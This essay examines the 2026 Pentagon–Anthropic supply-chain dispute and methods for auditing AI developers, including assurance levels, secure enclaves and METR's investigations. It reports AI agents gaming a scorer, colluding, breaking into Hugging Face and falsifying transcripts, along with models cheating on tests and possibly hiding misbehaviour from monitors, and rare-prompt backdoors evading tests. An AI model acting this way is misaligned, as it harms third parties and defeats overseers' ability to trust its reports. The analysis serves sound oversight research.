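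The Pentagon would also choose which cases the engineer saw. Like Milgrom's salesman, it could pass on the harmless mistakes and withhold the embarrassing ones, and Anthropic would have no way to know how many cases were missing.

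## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on terms?

Until late 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic worked together even though neither could check much of what the other told it. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's records from before 2 March 2026 contain no concern that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. By that date, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had already announced that it was one.

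### From "any lawful use" to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025, the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In such warfare, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude could identify an object as a military target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch the strike without a human.

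On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order came under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Amodei and Michael kept exchanging emails and draft contract terms, but both sides also argued their case in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

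Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By an account that the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's product from its systems on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would imply that the government needed the same product he was threatening to exclude as a risk.

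Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, wrote in her preliminary injunction ruling that these measures would, for example, bar the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website and bar a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor.

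The paperwork followed Hegseth's announcement. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, one business day later, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two different laws on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

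### Four pages about a black box

The government later dropped Michael's most alarming charge, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael also warned that Claude would "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but a Claude model does not change after delivery.

Michael argued that because AI models are opaque, the next version might still contain a change that the Pentagon had not approved and could not find. The Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

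The Pentagon had little evidence that Anthropic was "hostile." Michael cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and an executive's question about a military operation. The record contained no explanation of how Anthropic might plant a hidden change. The Pentagon had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, but the government did not claim that the audit had found anything wrong.

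Anthropic pointed to the tests that each new version must first pass, which use prompts that imitate the intended work. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage, but in principle they could. If a developer trained a model to give bad answers to one prompt in a million, perhaps only those that mentioned a certain port, a test with 10,000 typical prompts would have about a 1% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic could open its training records to the Pentagon, but a company that planned sabotage would leave it out of the records, and the records can't show what a company will do to a model it has not yet trained.

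The same is true of every other developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The only difference left was trust, and the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic mainly because of how the company had argued with it. Arguing that way is weak evidence of planned sabotage, since a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet than to announce its objections and lose the work.

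The Pentagon had a stronger reason to worry than sabotage. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. This training might lead Claude to refuse a lawful military task in a situation nobody had tested, even if nobody at Anthropic had planned it. Other developers' models might do the same, but Anthropic had told the Pentagon that there were lawful tasks it did not want Claude to perform. The Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether that view had affected the training. Even Anthropic's staff could not have told the Pentagon how often such refusals would happen.

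### Was Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic's central claim was also hard to check. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended if the Pentagon used it for mass surveillance.

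The Pentagon could check Anthropic's claim itself, because it had the model, the classified data and testers who already compared Claude's answers with those of humans. Anthropic had far less evidence. It did not have the Pentagon's prompts, so it had to extrapolate from other kinds of work. The California court describes emails containing explanations and draft contract terms, but does not mention either side showing the other any tests of Claude on weapons tasks.

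The Pentagon may have lacked the staff to do such testing. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an October GAO report, which found that the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions as of February 2026. The Pentagon's Responsible AI council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Other Pentagon offices also test models, so someone may still have been able to run a trial.

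A trial might not have settled whether to let Claude fire, even if both sides had accepted the results. Suppose Claude had misidentified 2% of the targets in a set of images and experienced officers had misidentified 3%. The Pentagon could have said that Claude was safer. Anthropic could have replied that an officer in doubt asks for a second look, whereas an autonomous system might repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets before anyone noticed.

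Anthropic's admission of weakness is easier to believe than a boast would be, especially since it lost the company a large customer. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, and Michael accused it of using the negotiations for public relations.

No test could settle other parts of the dispute. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, which is a legal and political judgment. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases", but Anthropic could not know what the Pentagon's lawyers would consider lawful in a future emergency.

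### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's use of two laws led to two lawsuits. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in federal court in California to challenge the orders of 27 February and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law that protects national security systems. The other designation rests on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

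Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets its AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

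The final rulings came on 27 August and 25 September, and they also went opposite ways.

| Issue | California court (§ 3252) | D.C. Circuit majority (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
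| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Late notice to Anthropic | A serious error | Harmless, if it was an error |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. Lin found no "articulable basis" for expecting the company to sabotage its model. She noted that many of the Pentagon's software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

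Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit, read § 4713 much more broadly. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On this reading, the law covers the risk that a developer will shape a product in a way that denies the customer some of its functions.

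The two courts interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. It added that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, the operation was the 3 January mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir.

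In Lin's account, Anthropic had resolved the CDC's problem with refused prompts, and nobody at the company had tried to stop the operation. These facts are very weak evidence of sabotage, which was the issue under § 3252. They are stronger evidence that Claude might someday fail to do what the Pentagon wanted, and that possibility was enough under the majority's reading of § 4713. The rulings therefore conflict less on this point than their outcomes suggest, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, the narrower law.

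### Trapped in amber

Anthropic argued that it cannot reach a model once it has been delivered. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". But Lin found that new versions created no emergency that could justify acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond, because the Pentagon decides when to install each one and tests it first.

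The Pentagon could have kept using a version it had already tested for a few more months while it heard Anthropic's side. Doing so for years would have left it behind anyone who had newer models, so it would still have depended on Anthropic's good faith. Any buyer of AI models depends on the developer in this way, however little remote access the developer has.

Both laws allow an agency to exclude a supplier only if the head of the agency determines in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why he rejected them. Hegseth stated in writing that no less intrusive measure was available, but his six identical letters to the committees did not discuss any such measures. Lin concluded that Hegseth had made no real determination.

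An obvious alternative was to use the ordinary purchasing rules to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The government objected that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this problem in his memorandum and that the ordinary rules appear to deal with risky subcontractors.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. That review would have been slow, since contractors build models into their products in many different ways. But a ban is nearly always quicker than an investigation, so if speed and convenience are enough to justify one, the requirement to consider milder measures will rarely prevent a ban.

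The courts also disagreed about the late notice. Lin found that Michael's memorandum rested on a "core misunderstanding" of Anthropic's technology, which the company could easily have corrected if the Pentagon had asked. When two parties cannot inspect each other's work, showing a charge to the accused before acting on it is one of the simplest ways to catch a mistake.

The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic was able to respond later. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. If so, correcting the error about remote access did not matter much to Hegseth's decision either. Government lawyers told the California court that such access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

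### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge on the D.C. Circuit panel, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026) in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. She also said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

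In her dissent, Henderson argued that the words around "manipulate" show what Congress meant by it. Nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe deliberate subversion and deceit, whereas Anthropic had been enforcing a contract term honestly and openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

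The wording of the law partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list, and "extract data" implies no particular motive, so the majority can argue that Congress required malice only where it used the word. But all developers shape their models' behaviour through training. If that counts as manipulation, the definition could cover the whole AI industry, and only the rest of the law, such as the requirement to consider milder measures, would limit an agency head.

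*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's own statements describe different threats. CCIA, a technology industry group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. Anthropic also complains that Hegseth claimed urgency in a single sentence, and that an American company got less chance to respond than the law gives suspected foreign terrorist organisations.

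The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

Meanwhile, the § 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removed the other designation and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. The government had conceded that no law authorised that ban. She also ruled against most of the civilian agencies that had carried out Trump's order, but left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

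### What was the quarrel about?

Much of the dispute fits a pattern in which neither side can verify what the other is doing. The Pentagon could not rule out a hidden change in a future model, and Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon stayed within any limit. A developer that could verify how its model was being used might have settled for narrower restrictions. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, states the Pentagon's side well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

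The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. On 24 February, Hegseth did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure, and he called Anthropic's concerns understandable. The government did not contest Anthropic's account of how its technology works. Even if the Pentagon had been able to inspect all of Claude's training and Anthropic had been able to read every prompt, they would still have had to settle who decides what the model may do.

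The Pentagon had a serious argument against letting suppliers restrict lawful uses. Elected leaders and their appointees, unlike a software company, answer to the public for how the country fights. If each supplier could forbid its own set of lawful uses, an officer might have to check several contracts before using one system. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule also applied to every AI vendor.

The D.C. Circuit majority found that the timing supported this explanation, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January. The Pentagon acted against the company only after Amodei rejected the term.

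Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, but thought a company could decline to supply its product for two purposes. It described these restrictions as essential to why it was founded, so better evidence about Claude would probably not have changed its mind about surveillance. These positions gave the two sides good reason to stop working together, but they do not explain why Hegseth also tried to keep contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

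Retaliation explains that better. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth denounced its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum gave the company's conduct in the press as one reason its risk level had risen. Michael was still hoping for a deal the day after Hegseth signed the determinations. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected the company to sabotage its products.

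Lin also relied on the government's own argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. That reading is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's finding that the refusal caused the designation, and it may go too far. On 24 February, Hegseth had made the designation depend on Anthropic's answer, and the government may have come up with a broader argument once it was in court. The D.C. Circuit majority also noted that Hegseth's post, despite its insults, was mostly a complaint about the refusal. Because Amodei refused in a public statement, nobody can fully separate the government's reaction to the refusal from its reaction to the publicity.

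The two sides most likely split because they disagreed over authority. The punishment probably reached so far beyond the Pentagon because of anger at Anthropic's public stance. Opacity mattered most afterwards. When the charge about switching Claude off failed, the government could still cite the danger of a corrupted future model, because no test could rule one out.

The dispute may also make developers less open with the agencies they supply. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. An executive who hears that a model is behaving oddly in the field may hesitate to ask about it, given how Michael treated Anthropic's question about an operation.

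## How much access does an outside auditor need?

An auditor that both the Pentagon and Anthropic trusted could have helped with part of their dispute. The auditor might have examined Claude's training for signs of tampering, or read a sample of the Pentagon's prompts, and told the other side only the conclusion. The reliability of that conclusion would have depended on how much the auditor had seen.

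### From answers to interviews

The most limited access lets an auditor send prompts to a model and read its output. This is enough to check whether the model can do a given task. If the developer also supplies a version with the safeguards off, the auditor can tell which refusals come from the safeguards and which from the model's training.

METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had both versions when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire. METR estimated the length of software tasks the model could finish half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number robust. An auditor who saw only the scores would have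 got the larger number and had no reason to doubt it.

METR was also concerned that later models might learn to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. It concluded that ordinary pre-release tests cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can read the weights, record the network's internal activity as it runs, and train it further. This helps most with checking claims that a model can't do something. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill or may be holding back, and a little extra training can bring out a hidden skill. But even with all the weights, an auditor can't be sure of finding a fault that only a rare prompt triggers, because interpretability is still too limited.

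Training records include the data, the logs and the accounts of what the company's chips were doing. An auditor needs them to check claims about how the developer made the model, for example that the test questions had not leaked into the training data. METR gave OpenAI credit for not penalising what the model writes in its reasoning, since such penalties might teach it to conceal its intentions. An auditor could confirm from the training logs that OpenAI had applied no such penalties, but not by prompting the model.

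A dishonest company might leave out damaging records. An auditor can detect such omissions through compute accounting, which means tracking all of the company's use of computing power. If the company's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in a year and its records account for only 93 million, the other 7 million could include a large undisclosed training run.

Company documents and interviews with staff help an auditor judge the company's reasoning and conduct. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In a 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence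 because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. An auditor can find this kind of weakness in an argument without access to the model.

Interviews can't show whether a safeguard works, so METR has also attacked safeguards from inside AI companies. One of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, reported in October 2026, also found new ones.

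Even an auditor with deep access can examine the wrong product. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers keep many versions of their models, including some adapted for one customer and delivered to that customer's own data centre. Claude Gov is one of these. An auditor could correctly report that the safeguards on commercial Claude block dangerous requests, even though the monitor on the Pentagon's version cannot block anything.

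### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at a higher level sees more and takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months of prompting one system, with safeguards on and off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
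| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months with one or more systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years of access to all models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
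| AAL-4 (very high) | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor would probably not find out that a developer had published only the best of five test runs. An AAL-2 auditor could catch this by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests and reading its logs. But auditors at these first two levels are looking for mistakes and carelessness, and a developer that set out to deceive them might well succeed. The Pentagon fears that Anthropic would secretly corrupt a future model, and only the top two levels address deliberate deception of that kind.

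The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Developers had given outsiders a few weeks with a single model, usually under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public. The developers also had a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper notes that work this limited would not count as an audit in some other fields. It forecast that AAL-2 would become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

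The top two levels need tools and institutions that do not exist yet. An AAL-3 auditor would follow every major training run and safety decision as it happened, and someone other than the company would have to pay. Accounting for all of a large developer's computing is also technically hard. An AAL-4 auditor would need to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips, partly through tests that destroy sample chips. Intended uses include verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. The paper tentatively estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

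Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from wider auditing. Still, a million-dollar audit is small compared with the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. A vendor with ten employees couldn't afford one, but might not have to, because one audit of a large developer's model could serve every vendor that builds on that model. Each vendor or agency would still need to test whatever the vendor had added.

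### Checking a secret without taking it away

The simplest way to protect a company's secrets during an audit is to keep them under the company's control while the auditor reads them. Brundage and colleagues suggest copying the "clean teams" used in mergers, where firms need to inspect confidential material before a deal is complete. A few named people sign a restrictive non-disclosure agreement and stay out of decisions in which the information would give them a conflict of interest. They read the material at the company's offices or on devices that the company monitors, and the company checks their report for secrets before they publish it. This works for almost any kind of evidence, but the company can see what the auditor reads, and it may be tempted to remove material that isn't secret from the report.

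Secure computing environments can hide the test as well as the model. They use an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The benefits agency could use one to test a developer's secret model on 1,000 confidential claim files:

1. The agency and the developer agree on a program that will run the model on the files, compare its summaries with a list of the correct diagnoses, and release only the number of omissions.
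2. They load the program into the enclave. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program, which lets both sides confirm that it is the one they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the model's weights and the agency sends its files, both encrypted so that only the enclave can unlock them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the number and deletes everything else.

The developer and the agency keep the weights and the files hidden from each other, but both still have to trust the chip's maker, and the developer can't learn what went wrong from a count of omissions alone. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried this method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, though Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

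Cryptographic proofs can let an auditor check which model produced an answer without having to trust the chip it ran on. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one weight were changed. The auditor then sends a prompt, and the developer returns the model's answer with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof confirms that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer, but reveals nothing else about the weights. It doesn't show that the answer is correct. Generating the proof also takes far more computing than generating the answer, so this method is not yet practical for routine tests of the largest models.

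The fingerprint is useful by itself and takes almost no effort to produce. If an audit report included the audited model's fingerprint, the Pentagon's cloud provider could compare it with the fingerprint of the model Anthropic delivered. A match would show that nobody had altered the model between the audit and delivery, but it would not reveal a hidden change made before the audit.

### Six days at OpenAI

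METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on unusually deep access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to message each other and broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand why.

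OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. The researchers could also question staff. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to provide a more complete set of transcripts.

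According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that most of the agents broke in to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. These agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them. A developer who thought the problem was theft might hide the answers better, which would have done little to stop these agents. The agents' final answers would not have shown the investigators the reason for the break-in.

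They also found several limits to what they could check:

- The main model involved accounted for about 95% of the agents. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so the investigators could read its past reasoning but not run new experiments on it.
- Nearly all the transcripts came from one week. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary with the same title that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans to fix the problem.
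- Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators saw no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out.

Three people working ten-hour days for six days would have had about eight minutes for each transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that it had lied. Auditors who depend on AI to read the evidence should at least use a model from a different developer for some of it.

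OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others.

### Who pays, and who can walk away?

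Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves from a job at an auditor to one at a developer, or the reverse. They also want an independent body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

METR does not charge the companies it assesses, but it depends on them in other ways. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw at any point before approving the release of its information, without METR telling the public.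 METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these terms and some of its later judgments, including which redactions it challenged.

The evidence is weaker because companies had the right to leave silently, as Milgrom's model would predict. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR was finding and withdrew. Publishing the list of companies that had started would have let readers draw their own conclusions.

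A company can also refuse access from the start. Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

Another objection is that findings go out of date. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was published in May and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. Auditors could then do yearly checks of things that change slowly, such as how a company decides to release a model, and automatically monitor settings that change every week. This seems right for the developer, but an agency would also need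 to tell the auditor when its integrator changed the prompt or connected a new data source.

Auditors are also a security risk. An auditor that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them and may be easier to break into than the developers themselves. In August, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. On-site work reduces this risk because the most valuable files never leave the developer.

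### Evaluators who stay

Some of these problems would be smaller if auditors could stay inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that AI companies host "embedded evaluators" with access like that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, made this one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development. Anthropic had committed to the idea without waiting for a law and had begun working with such evaluators.

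An evaluator embedded in an AI company could examine a new version of a model before release and hear about an incident on the day it happened. The company would have less control over which evidence the evaluator saw. But evaluators who spend months working beside a company's staff may come to share their outlook, and a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposal met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing that commercial competition makes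 AI's dangers worse but questioning whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic could benefit from rules that require developers to host embedded evaluators. A large developer can easily afford to host a few, while a small competitor might struggle, and rules that slow every developer help the one in the lead. That is a good reason to apply the duty only to the most advanced developers and to have someone other than the companies choose and pay the evaluators. It is a weaker reason to reject embedded evaluators altogether, because they could also find out if Anthropic's own claims were false. Karpf's objection to self-regulation applies more to Anthropic's voluntary scheme than to a law that gives evaluators the right to stay and to publish.

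### Who audits the agency?

All of these arrangements examine developers. No comparable system lets an outsider check an agency's use of AI and report to the developer. GAO's 2026 report looked at how agencies buy AI, but the developer of a benefits tool could not learn from it whether caseworkers read the files the tool summarizes.

The closest government equivalent to an outside auditor is an inspector general, who heads a watchdog office inside a federal department. Inspectors general have a legal right to their department's records and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They can employ people with security clearances, and the department cannot quietly withdraw from an audit the way a company could withdraw from METR's. In these respects, inspectors general start with better access than any auditor of a developer has had.

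Inspectors general are not fully independent. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. The Secretary of Defense can also stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence if he decides that national security requires it, but he must then give Congress his reasons. Even when auditors have access, outsiders may not learn what they found. For example, the Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab strike.

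An auditor with a security clearance, chosen jointly by the Pentagon and a developer, might be more acceptable to both. The auditor could read prompts on the Pentagon's own computers and tell the developer only whether the Pentagon's use had stayed within agreed limits. The auditor would do better to start with the offices that hold data on Americans, read every prompt they sent, and ask staff there what they use the model for than to rely on a random sample. If ten prompts in a million broke a ban on mass surveillance, an auditor who read 3,000 at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. The developer would need a contractual right to the auditor's conclusion.

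The auditor and the agency's lawyers might still disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. It is easier to check whether caseworkers notice when the tool leaves something out. An inspector general could take 50 closed claims, delete one diagnosis from the tool's summary of each, and mix them into the caseworkers' normal queue, with a safeguard to stop the agency from acting on the results. If the caseworkers caught only 20 of the 50 omissions, the agency would know that its human review was much weaker than it had told the developer.

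## What do government testing centres learn, and whom can they tell?

An inspector general can read an agency's secrets but rarely has staff with the technical skill to examine an AI model. Several governments run testing centres that have such staff, and developers let these centres examine models before release. The evaluators can hold security clearances and have no product to sell, so in principle they could check a developer's claims and tell the agencies that buy its models what they found. In practice, they look for only a few kinds of danger, and in the United States they can now share their findings with fewer people.

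### From agreement to feedback

The main American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It depends on agreements with developers to test unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those two agreements gave NIST access to major models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

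On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that, with these agreements, five large developers give CAISI early access. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the software industry group BSA welcomed the news and called CAISI the right place for this work.

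According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a developer gives CAISI a model before public release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators want this version because someone might later get around the safeguards or steal the weights. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret questions. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The developer can then fix weaknesses before release, but the agreements don't require it to.

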